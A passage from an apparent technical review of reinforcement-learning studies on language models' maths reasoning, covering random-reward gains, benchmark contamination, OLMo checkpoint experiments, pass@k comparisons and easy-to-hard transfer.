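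Suppose a model has memorized the solution to a problem but recites it in only 30% of attempts. It is always right when it recites, and it solves the problem in 40% of its other attempts. Its success rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%. If training makes it recite in 80% of attempts, its success rate rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 88%. The model has learned no mathematics and no new answers, and it would still solve an unseen problem only 40% of the time.

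This would also explain why a model that had stored the test didn't score higher from the start. The prompt may have interfered with recall. Given 40% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an accuracy of 1.3% on AIME 2024 with Qwen's official chat template and 14.2% without it. On MATH-500, taking the most likely token each time, its accuracy was 10.0% with the template and 41.2% without. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official system prompt, so their untrained model probably had trouble recalling what it had stored. Almost any training that reduced this interference could then have raised the score.

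Recall therefore likely explains a substantial part of the gains on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but no experiment has reliably measured how much. Changing the numbers in the MATH-500 problems would help measure this, because the method would stay the same but a memorized answer would be wrong. Shao and colleagues informally tested this with a base-six question. The model did better with the altered numbers than with the original ones, the opposite of what we would expect from recall, but a single question is weak evidence.

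## Models whose training data is known

Outsiders can't settle how much of Qwen2.5-Math's gain is recall, because Alibaba released the model but not its training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models with their training data and many intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can search that data for test problems and start reinforcement learning from different checkpoints of the same model. If random rewards help from a later checkpoint but not from an earlier one, neither architecture nor size can be the reason, and anyone can look up the training data added between them.

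The first comparison of rewards used only finished OLMo 2 models, and correct labels were the only reward that clearly helped them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026), Yu Mao and colleagues examined the model's earlier stages.

### One model at 37 points in its training

OLMo-2-7B's pre-training used 3,896 billion tokens, mostly from the web. Mid-training then added a curated mixture with more task-focused text. Mao and colleagues took 25 checkpoints from pre-training and 12 from the first 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They trained each checkpoint separately with GRPO for 500 steps, in four runs with correct rewards and eight with rewards decided by a fair coin flip.

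To prevent models from answering from memory, they generated 1,000 short word problems from templates and held back 200 for testing. In a typical problem, a shopper buys three items at $8 each and pays $84, and the model has to calculate the change. The table lists the gains in percentage points for eight of the 37 checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Score before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards | Best random run |
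|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| Pre-training, 462 billion | 3.5% | +1.8 | −0.5 | 4.5% |
| Pre-training, 839 billion | 3.5% | +27.6 | −0.5 | 4.0% |
| Pre-training, 3,896 billion (last) | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| Mid-training, 5 billion (first) | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |
| Mid-training, 13 billion | 19.0% | +80.4 | −11.8 | 20.0% |
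| Mid-training, 21 billion | 26.0% | +73.5 | +13.3 | 89.5% |
| Mid-training, 50 billion (last) | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

Mao and colleagues divide this history into three stages. The model is "dormant" while neither reward helps, "receptive" once correct rewards help, and "autodidactic", or self-taught, once random rewards help too. The step from dormant to receptive is well supported, because two checkpoints with the same low score before training with rewards responded very differently to correct ones. The checkpoint at 462 billion tokens reached an average of 5.3%, and the one at 839 billion reached 31.1%.

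The evidence for the autodidactic stage is weaker. Four of the eight runs at the first mid-training checkpoint ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four ended at 17.5% or less, so the average of all eight has a standard error of about 12 points. This checkpoint had the largest average gain of the twelve checkpoints, only three of which gained more than ten points. The gain from random rewards averaged 3.7 points across all twelve, slightly less than at the last pre-training checkpoint.

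Mid-training clearly changed the range of outcomes. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pre-training checkpoints ended at 50% or higher, but 15 of the 96 from mid-training checkpoints did. Another 20 reached 50% at a scheduled test and then fell back, so later random updates often undid earlier gains.

This variability may explain why the finished OLMo 2 model improved so little in the first comparison. Mao and colleagues ran 32 seeds from the last mid-training checkpoint. Three runs gained more than ten points, and 15 ended at 5% or below. A single run would therefore have had about a 9% chance of showing a large gain.

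Mid-training is a plausible cause of the wider range, but the comparison doesn't show which part of it matters. The mixture included the training half of GSM8K and other text in the same style, so the model had already seen problems of the same type as the new test problems. The learning-rate schedule also changed. Results on short Python exercises looked similar, with no random-reward run above 1.5% in pre-training and a best score of 19.0% in mid-training.

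### What the scorer counted

The main scorer in this study looks for a marked final answer and, if there is none, takes the last number in the response. A base model often answers the question and then invents another, so the last number may belong to the wrong problem. Mao and colleagues therefore also tried a rule that ignores everything after the model starts a new question. Under that rule, the last pre-training checkpoint starts at 41.5% instead of 2.5%, so about half of its 79.5-point gain from correct rewards may come from learning to stop after answering.

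The rule hardly affects the first mid-training checkpoint, which starts at 14.5% instead of 13.5%, so its gains from random rewards must have another source. One clue comes from a stricter scorer, which requires the answer on a separate line in the form specified in the prompt. All 15 high-scoring random-reward runs fall below 50% on this scorer, and 11 score zero.

These models had moved away from the requested format. One model, trained with random rewards on unrelated questions, scored 86.5% with the main scorer and zero with the strict one. It worked through the shopping problem in two ordinary sentences and gave the correct amount of change. Random updates may have pushed such models from a layout in which they calculated badly to one in which they calculated well. That would fit the earlier explanation of why chance drift can help a model that initially performs below its ability. But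 Mao and colleagues don't have the trained models' complete outputs, so they can't say how common this was.

### The same answers given to two checkpoints

The later checkpoint might gain more only because it writes better answers for the coin to reward. Chen et al. had proposed a theory of this kind, in which stronger models do less damage because they offer fewer wrong answers to reward by chance. Mao and colleagues tested whether the answers alone could explain the difference:

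1. The last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint each wrote four answers to 500 problems.
2. A coin toss decided the reward for each answer.
3. Both checkpoints then trained on both sets of answers, with identical rewards within each set.

They repeated this 16 times with fresh answers and tosses. The last column uses the rule that ignores text after a new question.

| Wrote the answers | Trained on them | Average gain | Runs gaining over 10 points | Score before and after, second rule |
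|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | +0.6 | 0 of 16 | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | +4.5 | 3 of 16 | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | +2.9 | 2 of 16 | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | +13.7 | 6 of 16 | 14.5% → 39.3% |

With either set of answers, the mid-training checkpoint gained more on average. Training rewarded the same mistakes in both models, so the quality of the answers can't explain the gap between them. The statistical support is weaker than the averages suggest, because only one of six comparisons planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple tests. That comparison measured how far scores moved in either direction, not how much they improved.

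One mid-training copy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% on answers written by the weaker checkpoint. The loss in this experiment had no clip term, so this is further evidence that a model can gain from random rewards without clipping.

The results can be read differently under the second scoring rule. The pre-training checkpoint started out better, and random rewards made it worse, while the mid-training checkpoint rose to about 39%, close to where the pre-training checkpoint had started. Perhaps the first stretch of mid-training disrupted an ability the model already had, and random updates partly restored it. This reading is tentative because nobody has validated the scoring rule, but a model can respond more to training because it has more to repair.

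### Random tokens with and without an instruction

The next experiment kept the coin-toss rewards but changed the training prompts. Mao and colleagues started from the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5% before this training, and tested it on real word problems in every condition. All conditions except the last kept the prompt's instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning.

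| Training prompts | Runs | Average final score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word problems | 32 | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Word problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions from MMLU | 16 | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens after the maths instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

One run that trained on random tokens after the instruction reached 68.5%, so the model can improve without a maths problem. On average, though, that condition lowered the score by three points. Scores reliably changed more with the instruction than without it, moving up or down by an average of 12.6 points compared with 1.1. Four runs with the instruction made large gains and none did without it, but that difference could be chance.

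The unprompted runs were not idle. By one measure, their trained weights moved at least as far as those in the runs with the instruction, so the updates apparently went in directions that have little to do with arithmetic. That fits the idea that random updates can reinforce useful behaviour only if the prompt draws it out. (The prompts without the instruction also excluded digits and words such as "solve", so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.)

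Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. With the instruction, its eight runs ended between 0% and 91.5%, and four gained more than ten points. With random tokens alone, all the runs stayed between 43% and 51%. One Llama-3.1-8B run rose to 64.0%, but the model's average fell by almost nine points with the instruction.

Prompts matter for Qwen2.5-Math too. Mao and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Clay et al., *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, which trained the model with random rewards on WildChat, a broad collection of prompts. The model improved little on MATH and got worse on the AMC, but it improved when the prompts were mathematical.

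### Reachability and the choice of seed

Mao and colleagues use the term "reachability" for how well a model could perform after further training under stated limits. If θ₀ is the starting model, B the training budget and J the test score, then

Reach(θ₀) = the largest value of E[J(A(θ₀))]

where A ranges over all permitted training procedures that fit the budget, and E is the average over the procedure's own randomness. Training with random rewards is one such procedure. The average score it produces is therefore a lower bound on reachability among methods that never consult the right answers.

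Their theorem states that the coin really does keep the right answers out. Let R be the reward, C whether the answer is correct, X the problem and H everything that happened earlier in training. Then

I(R; C | H, X) = 0

I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict the other. The proof compares two training runs that use the same random numbers but different answer keys. Both runs start from the same model, so they draw the same first answer, toss the same coin and make the same update. The same is true at every later step, so replacing the answer key with a wrong one would not change the trained model.

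This rules out the reward as a source of correct answers, but it doesn't guarantee a gain, and the prompt can still affect what kind of task the model attempts. It also no longer applies once someone uses test scores to pick a run, because choosing the best of N finished models can add up to log₂ N bits of information about the right answers, or 3 bits for eight runs and 5 for 32.

Reporting the best run instead of the average can greatly raise a score. At the first mid-training checkpoint, the average run ended at 40.3% and the best at 77.5%. With random tokens after the maths instruction, the average run ended below the starting score and the best ended 48 points above it. The best score tends to rise with the number of runs. If 15% of runs succeed, the chance of at least one success is 48% with four runs and 73% with eight.

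Averages are therefore the fairer measure, and reachability is defined as an average. Yet the charts of the three stages in *Probe with Participation Trophies* mostly plot the best of four runs for correct rewards and the best of eight for random ones. The choice of training settings also relied partly on the answer key. Mao and colleagues chose the learning rate partly from an earlier sweep of 1,224 runs, all from mid-training checkpoints, so the settings may favour those checkpoints over earlier ones.

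### Random rewards as a check for leaks

If random rewards bring out memorised answers, a developer could use them to check for contamination. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the next generation of OLMo models, describes such a test. The developers first decontaminated the training data by removing overlaps with the evaluation problems, then applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Correct rewards improved performance strongly. Random rewards left it flat or made it worse, which the report treats as evidence that decontamination worked.

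This result is expected if the data is clean, but a score can stay flat for other reasons. OLMo 2's average also did not rise at four of the twelve mid-training checkpoints, on a test where contamination wasn't the issue. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained nothing from random rewards, even though it could complete some MATH-500 problems from partial text.

Mao and colleagues also got a different result from a checkpoint late in Olmo 3's mid-training. On their generated word problems, random rewards raised its average from 30.0% to 47.7%. Four of the eight runs gained more than ten points, and the best reached 90.0%. At the last pre-training checkpoint, random rewards lowered the average from 15.5% to 8.3%. The two studies used different tests and training settings, and a late mid-training checkpoint isn't quite the finished base model, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But if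 random rewards can produce a gain like this on new problems, a gain doesn't prove a leak either.

Mid-training also affects ordinary RLVR. *Olmo 3* compares two early mid-trained versions of the base model and finds that mid-training can determine whether reinforcement learning leads to longer, more complex reasoning. It recommends using reinforcement learning runs to compare mid-training mixtures.

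### Tasks the model is already good at

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from both spurious rewards and one-example training to how strong the model already was on the task, which they call model-task alignment. To separate this strength from contamination, they needed tasks on which a model does well without having memorized the questions.

The partial-text test from *Reasoning or Memorization?* was used to check whether the models had memorized questions from KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen nor Llama completed a single question, even when given 80% of the text. Both models still had strong pass@k results on two of KOR-Bench's five parts, Operation and Counterfactual.

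For the logic tests, the training problems came from SynLogic. The table gives some of the results, including those on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks.

| Model and test | Classed as strong? | Possible contamination? | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Yes | Yes | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | Yes | No | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
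| Qwen, Counterfactual | Yes | No | 17.2% | 30.8% | 79.6% |
| Llama, Operation | Yes | No | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama, Counterfactual | Yes | No | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.8% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | No | No | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | No | No | 1.5% | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| Qwen, BBH | No | No | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |

The Operation results are the best evidence here that contamination doesn't explain all the gains. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26.4 points on questions it showed no sign of having memorized, nearly half the gain from correct rewards. Code doesn't seem to explain such gains either. Llama wrote no code on Operation before or after training with random rewards. On MATH-500, random rewards raised Qwen's use of code slightly, from 89.1% to 94.2%, while correct rewards cut it to 12.4%.

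Existing strength predicts the gains less well than Wu and colleagues suggest. Qwen started higher on BBH than on any of its "strong" tasks in the table, but random rewards lowered its BBH score by 12.5 points. Some BBH questions may be easy to guess, which would inflate its starting score. On Counterfactual, incorrect labels lowered both models' scores. Test-time reinforcement learning, which trains on majority votes, raised Llama's MATH-500 score from 32.5% to 41.2%, a larger gain than correct rewards produced, although maths is supposedly one of its weak areas.

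Answer format could also explain some of the gains. On Operation, rewarding format alone gave Llama 8.4 points, almost the same as the 8.8 from random rewards. For Qwen, format gave only 10.0 of the 26.4 points, so something else must have contributed. Wu and colleagues report one figure for each combination of model, reward and task. Given how much Mao's runs differed when only the seed changed, a single random-reward result needs repeating before it can be treated as strong evidence.

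A further experiment supports the idea more firmly. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen only by penalising wrong answers, discarding all the rewarded ones. It reached 68.7% on MATH-500, close to the 71.0% from ordinary training, but stayed at 1.5% on SynLogic. Training only on the right answers raised its SynLogic score to 24.8%. Penalising wrong answers helps when a model can already produce good alternatives. On puzzles it can rarely solve, it first has to find a right answer and be rewarded for it.

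### How much contamination still explains

Contamination can't be necessary for a gain from random rewards, because some OLMo runs improved greatly on problems that didn't exist when the model was trained. It may still explain why Qwen2.5-Math gained so reliably. Shao and colleagues found consistent gains of about 21 points on MATH-500 with standard GRPO, whereas OLMo 2's mid-training checkpoints gained under four points on average and many runs collapsed. Memorized solutions could explain the difference, but so could training on a trillion tokens of mathematical text, or a training set-up that suits Qwen better.

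The OLMo results also make it harder to classify models as contaminated or clean. A model trained on thousands of GSM-style solutions hasn't memorised a newly generated problem, but it has learned from many problems like it. If random rewards then raise its score, they may be bringing out a procedure the model had already learned and can apply to new problems. Such a procedure is real mathematical ability, even though the random rewards didn't teach it.

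Researchers could run a more decisive experiment with open models. They could take one OLMo checkpoint, continue mid-training on two copies, and add a set of test problems with solutions to the data for only one of them. Training both copies with random rewards, using enough seeds to compare averages, would measure how much the leak adds. It would also show whether the check in *Olmo 3* can detect a known leak.

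## What correct rewards add to the base model

Gains from random rewards show that some of the improvement in RLVR is elicitation. Correct rewards produced larger gains in the experiments on generated arithmetic and on OLMo checkpoints, but those gains could still come from more elicitation. To find out whether correct rewards teach a model to solve new problems, researchers sample the base model many times and check whether it ever solves the problems that the trained model solves.

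If a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 0.02. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.006, so its pass@256 is about 0.994. If training raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 percentage points and pass@256 by less than one. The trained model is far more useful, but it hasn't gained a solution that the base model lacked. If the base model's success rate were zero, its pass@k would be zero for every k, and extra attempts would never let it match a trained model that could solve the problem.

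Failing every one of a finite number of attempts doesn't prove that a model's success rate is zero. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all of 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Formatting affects the test much less than it affects a single score, because a base model that often doesn't box its answer will usually box a few right ones among 256 attempts.

### The result that started the debate

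In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to mathematics, programming and questions about images. For maths, they used Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on MATH-500 and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually went ahead. On Minerva Math, the 32B base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

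They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 problems from a competition collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training step | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

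At step 150, the trained model scored a point higher than the base model on MATH-500 even with 256 attempts, and models trained with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly outperformed the base model on Omni-MATH. But between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems.

Small groups of rollouts may explain part of this loss. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, about 85% of groups of eight contain no right answer and give no signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems can make the model lose the rare solution. Only about 52% of groups of 32 would contain no right answer. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from eight to 32, the trained model did slightly better at large k, but the base model still overtook it.

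Learning from a stronger model's written solutions had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and imitated DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above its base model at every k. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, looked for the cause by sampling 256 answers per problem from models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and grouping similar ones. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, and also reduced the number of distinct right ones. Imitation added distinct right solutions but left the wrong ones in place. (The grouping relied on shared strings of characters, so a solution in new words could count as a new solution.)

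When researchers train small open models on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, most of the gain comes from more reliably solving problems the base model could already solve sometimes. This finding has held up well. Yue and colleagues went further and concluded that every reasoning path in the trained models was already present in the base models. That does not hold as a general rule, because later work contains at least two fairly clear exceptions.

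A direct check on one of the models from the spurious-reward experiments supports the weaker version. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a crossover in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, whose pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after training. Those figures match 20 and 19 correct answers out of 30, so the drop could be a single problem.

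### Right answers from wrong reasoning

At large k, a base model can also get right answers by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random from that range would score about 64% on pass@1,024, because that is its chance of hitting a given answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed the AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally answer without any working, which left 18 of 30. The curves still crossed. They then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems, and the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge. This is good evidence that the base model wasn't only guessing, but six problems are too few to measure how much guessing contributed to the curves.

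In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written working, are right. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution several times, and the team checked some of its verdicts by hand.

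Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which is newer than the base model. It was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva Math. They suggest that MATH-500 and AMC were either easy for the base model or that it had memorized the solutions.

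They also explain how a reward that depends only on the answer can improve the reasoning. The final answer is an imperfect check on the reasoning, so the rule for imperfect checkers applies. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, sound reasoning earns more than the average reward, and GRPO makes it more likely.

The argument assumes that the model already reasons soundly some of the time, so it describes training as making that sound reasoning more frequent. The AIME results suggest a larger change, in which the trained model properly solves some problems that the base model rarely or never reasons through soundly. The judge, a small language model, could easily have exaggerated this difference by marking down the base model's untidy but correct working, and the study tested only one pair of models this way.

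Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO run and tracked training questions that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. On these questions, the share of answers that were correct rose faster than the share that were both correct and soundly reasoned, so the model probably learned partly to reach the right answer without a valid argument.

### Longer training on more kinds of task

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. ProRL, by Mingjie Liu and others (2025), reported that training for longer and on more varied tasks expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier studies had trained on one subject and with too few updates for real exploration to begin. The team reported new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss on pass@k.

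ProRL started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, as Matsutani and colleagues point out. A comparison with an ordinary base model would therefore mix the effect of imitation with that of reinforcement learning. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, avoided this by comparing 20 released models, including the later ProRL v2, with the exact models they started from. Each model answered every problem eight times under a fixed limit on length. Yang then split the change in pass@1 into three parts:

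- **Finishing** is the part that comes from giving an answer before the limit.
- **Reliability** is the part that comes from being right more often once finished.
- **Reach** is the part that comes from problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems, even though eight attempts is a lenient test of novelty. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, about five held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

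The other two parts depended on the length limit. Sixteen of the models trained under limits that their starting models rarely hit. On physics, they gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. ProRL v2 trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which its starting model often hit. Its physics gain at that limit came entirely from finishing.

A higher token limit can replace much of that kind of training. Yang picked problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the starting models at a limit of about 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the starting models got 44% of these problems right and the trained models got 68%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models got 80% right.

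These results suggest that long training did not greatly widen the range of mathematics and physics problems ProRL v2 could solve. Yang didn't test the other kinds of task it trained on, so the range may have widened there. The main physics set included only problems that another starting model could sometimes solve, which limits how much widening it could show. However, Yang also found little widening on 671 unfiltered problems.

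### Problems the base model never solves

With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO can't learn from a problem until at least one rollout succeeds. Partial credit removes this obstacle. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on families of programming problems that it had initially failed on every attempt. The training first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, then only for passing all of them. After a period of exploration, the model suddenly found the key strategy, and its pass@k rose by nearly 100 points. This is one of the two exceptions to Yue and colleagues' claim.

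Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, make a similar argument from a single AIME 2025 problem, which asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 such that

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include x = y = 0, so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

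Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Training on it with a right-or-wrong reward raised the success rate to 10.2%. With partial credit for five intermediate steps, which another language model checked, the rate reached 92.2%.

Clay and colleagues conclude that the supposed ceiling on RLVR comes from all-or-nothing rewards. Their experiment shows that partial credit can make learning much faster, but not that it teaches the model something it couldn't do. The untrained model already succeeded 3.9% of the time, which gives a pass@64 of about 92%. They also trained a copy of the model to avoid the right answer, and it gave that answer in none of 128 attempts. This copy stayed at 0% with either reward, although with partial credit it did relearn some of the intermediate steps. Their experiments with a movie quotation have the same weakness. Partial credit raised one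 model's rate of producing the quotation from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, but the starting rate already gives a pass@256 of about 71%.

The other exception, *AuXSpec* (2026), used reinforcement learning to train a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, on the more practical task of writing formal descriptions of what a program should do. The starting model, which had already learned from written examples, solved 85.7% of 300 problems within 256 attempts, and the trained model solved 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed only one that the starting model solved. With eight attempts, the trained model solved 88.2%, more than the starting model did with 256. The starting model might close some of the gap with thousands of attempts, but no crossover like the one in mathematics had appeared by 256.

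### The few decisions that training changes

Pass@k shows whether a base model can solve a problem, but comparing the base and trained models token by token shows what training changed. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* had base models answer MATH-500 and recorded which token the trained version ranked highest at each point. The two models' choices rarely differed. Where they did, the base model was unusually uncertain, and the trained model chose one of the base model's other top-ranked tokens.

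Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much these disagreements matter. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and evaluated it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Then they had the base model write each answer, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They also tried simpler changes to the base model.

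| How the model wrote its answers | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's first choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The base model recovered 90.5% of the training gain by borrowing about 4% of its tokens from the trained model. Prompting it to start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain without any borrowed tokens. Better prompts had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-Math.

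The remaining gain is harder to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at set points cut its score by more than half. The benefit depends on making the right choice at the right moment. On the AIME problem above, the base model's sample answer missed that both factors share a pair. With the borrowed tokens, the model checked for the overlap and got 117.

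In a 6,200-token answer, 4% is about 250 tokens, so "a few decisions" is slightly misleading. About three-quarters of the textual substitutions that Zhang and colleagues examined in successful answers to hard problems were ordinary changes of wording. Each substitution also affects everything the base model writes next, and the answers with tokens from the trained model were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The experiment therefore shows where the trained model influences the answer, but not that a handful of substitutions would be enough.

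Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RLVR only makes the base model's likely answers more likely. They used a sampling method that raises the probability of the model's most likely options without training. On MATH-500 it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain for three models, and on the AIME it gave no consistent improvement. These results suggest that correct rewards change which options are most likely as well as how likely they are, though the test is imperfect because the method also left more AIME answers unfinished.

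At 256 attempts, the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, while the base model with borrowed tokens reached 67.5%. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model but narrowly misses significance over the base model alone. The trained model's better choices therefore don't have to come with its loss of variety, and its own pass@256 is an incomplete measure of what it learned.

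*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) interprets similar evidence to mean that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use skills it already has, and that imitating a stronger model can give it new ones. This account fits most of the maths results well. It fits the programming problems in *RL Grokking Recipe* less well, unless the key strategy was a new combination of steps the model already knew.

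### Small models and short runs

Several of these conclusions apply only to small open models and fairly short training. The crossover in pass@k comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues' own training runs lasted at most 450 steps. The near-absence of reach comes from models that had already learned by imitation to write long reasoning. The 4% figure comes from one 4-billion-parameter model, and two other models gave supporting results on easier problems.

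With a right-or-wrong reward, the algorithm can learn from a problem only if at least one attempt succeeds. This applies to a model of any size, but it becomes less of a limit as training gets longer. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. In a single group of eight attempts, it will almost certainly fail every time. If training returns to the problem 1,000 times, the chance of at least one success is about 55%, and that one right answer gets a large advantage. Training on other problems may also raise the success rate. A ceiling that holds for 450 steps might therefore not hold for a run many times as long, and Yue and colleagues leave that question open.

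They also leave open whether a model could learn more by acting repeatedly in an environment and responding to feedback, since their test covers only single answers. Outside researchers can't settle either question for the largest commercial models, because the comparison requires the version from before reinforcement learning, which developers of closed models don't release.

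## What follows for claims of transfer from easy to hard problems

Easy-to-hard generalization means a model trained only on easy problems also gets better at harder ones of the same kind. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) gives the example of training on three-step planning tasks and testing on five-step ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists easy-to-hard generalization among the methods that might let people with limited abilities steer systems more capable than they are.

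One-example training looks like an extreme case of easy-to-hard transfer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could already do most of the sail problem, yet training on it doubled the model's MATH-500 score and more than doubled its AIME 2024 score. To measure the label's contribution, though, one has to subtract what the model would have gained without it.

### The gain on each test

The table splits the gain using two of Wang and colleagues' runs. The format run rewarded any readable answer, correct or not, on 1,209 problems. The correct-reward run rewarded the correct answer to the sail problem. The last column shows how many more questions the correct-reward run got right than the format run.

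| Test | Untrained | Format reward | Correct reward, one problem | Share of gain that format reproduces | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0% | 65.0% | 72.8% | 79% | 39 of 500 |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1% | 45.9% | 51.6% | 76% | 2.3 of 40 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2% | 29.9% | 33.5% | 68% | 24 of 675 |
| Minerva Math | 8.1% | 17.6% | 29.8% | 44% | 33 of 272 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 5.4% | 7.1% | 32% | 0.5 of 30 |
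| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 15.4% | 18% | 2.1 of 30 |

Format explains less of the gain on the two AIME exams, where training had less formatting to fix. The untrained model already boxed 75% of its AIME 2024 answers and 81% of its AIME 2025 answers, compared with 60% on MATH-500. The smaller role of format is therefore weak evidence that real transfer is strongest on the hardest problems. The gains are also small. One-example training added 8.7 points on AIME 2024, or about 2.6 problems out of 30, and 2.5 points on AIME 2025, or three-quarters of a problem. Wang and colleagues ran each exam eight times, so the 2025 gain amounts to 17 right answers out of 240 instead of 11.

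The AIME shares are too imprecise to interpret closely. The untrained model's AIME 2024 score rose from 6.7% to 8.8% when the training software saved the model at a different numerical precision. That increase is larger than the 1.6 points that the format reward added.

The 2024 exam shows a gain that format rewards didn't reproduce. But it is the older exam, and the 7B version of the model could reconstruct six of its 30 problems from partial text. On the newer exam, the gain beyond what format rewards produced is half a problem.

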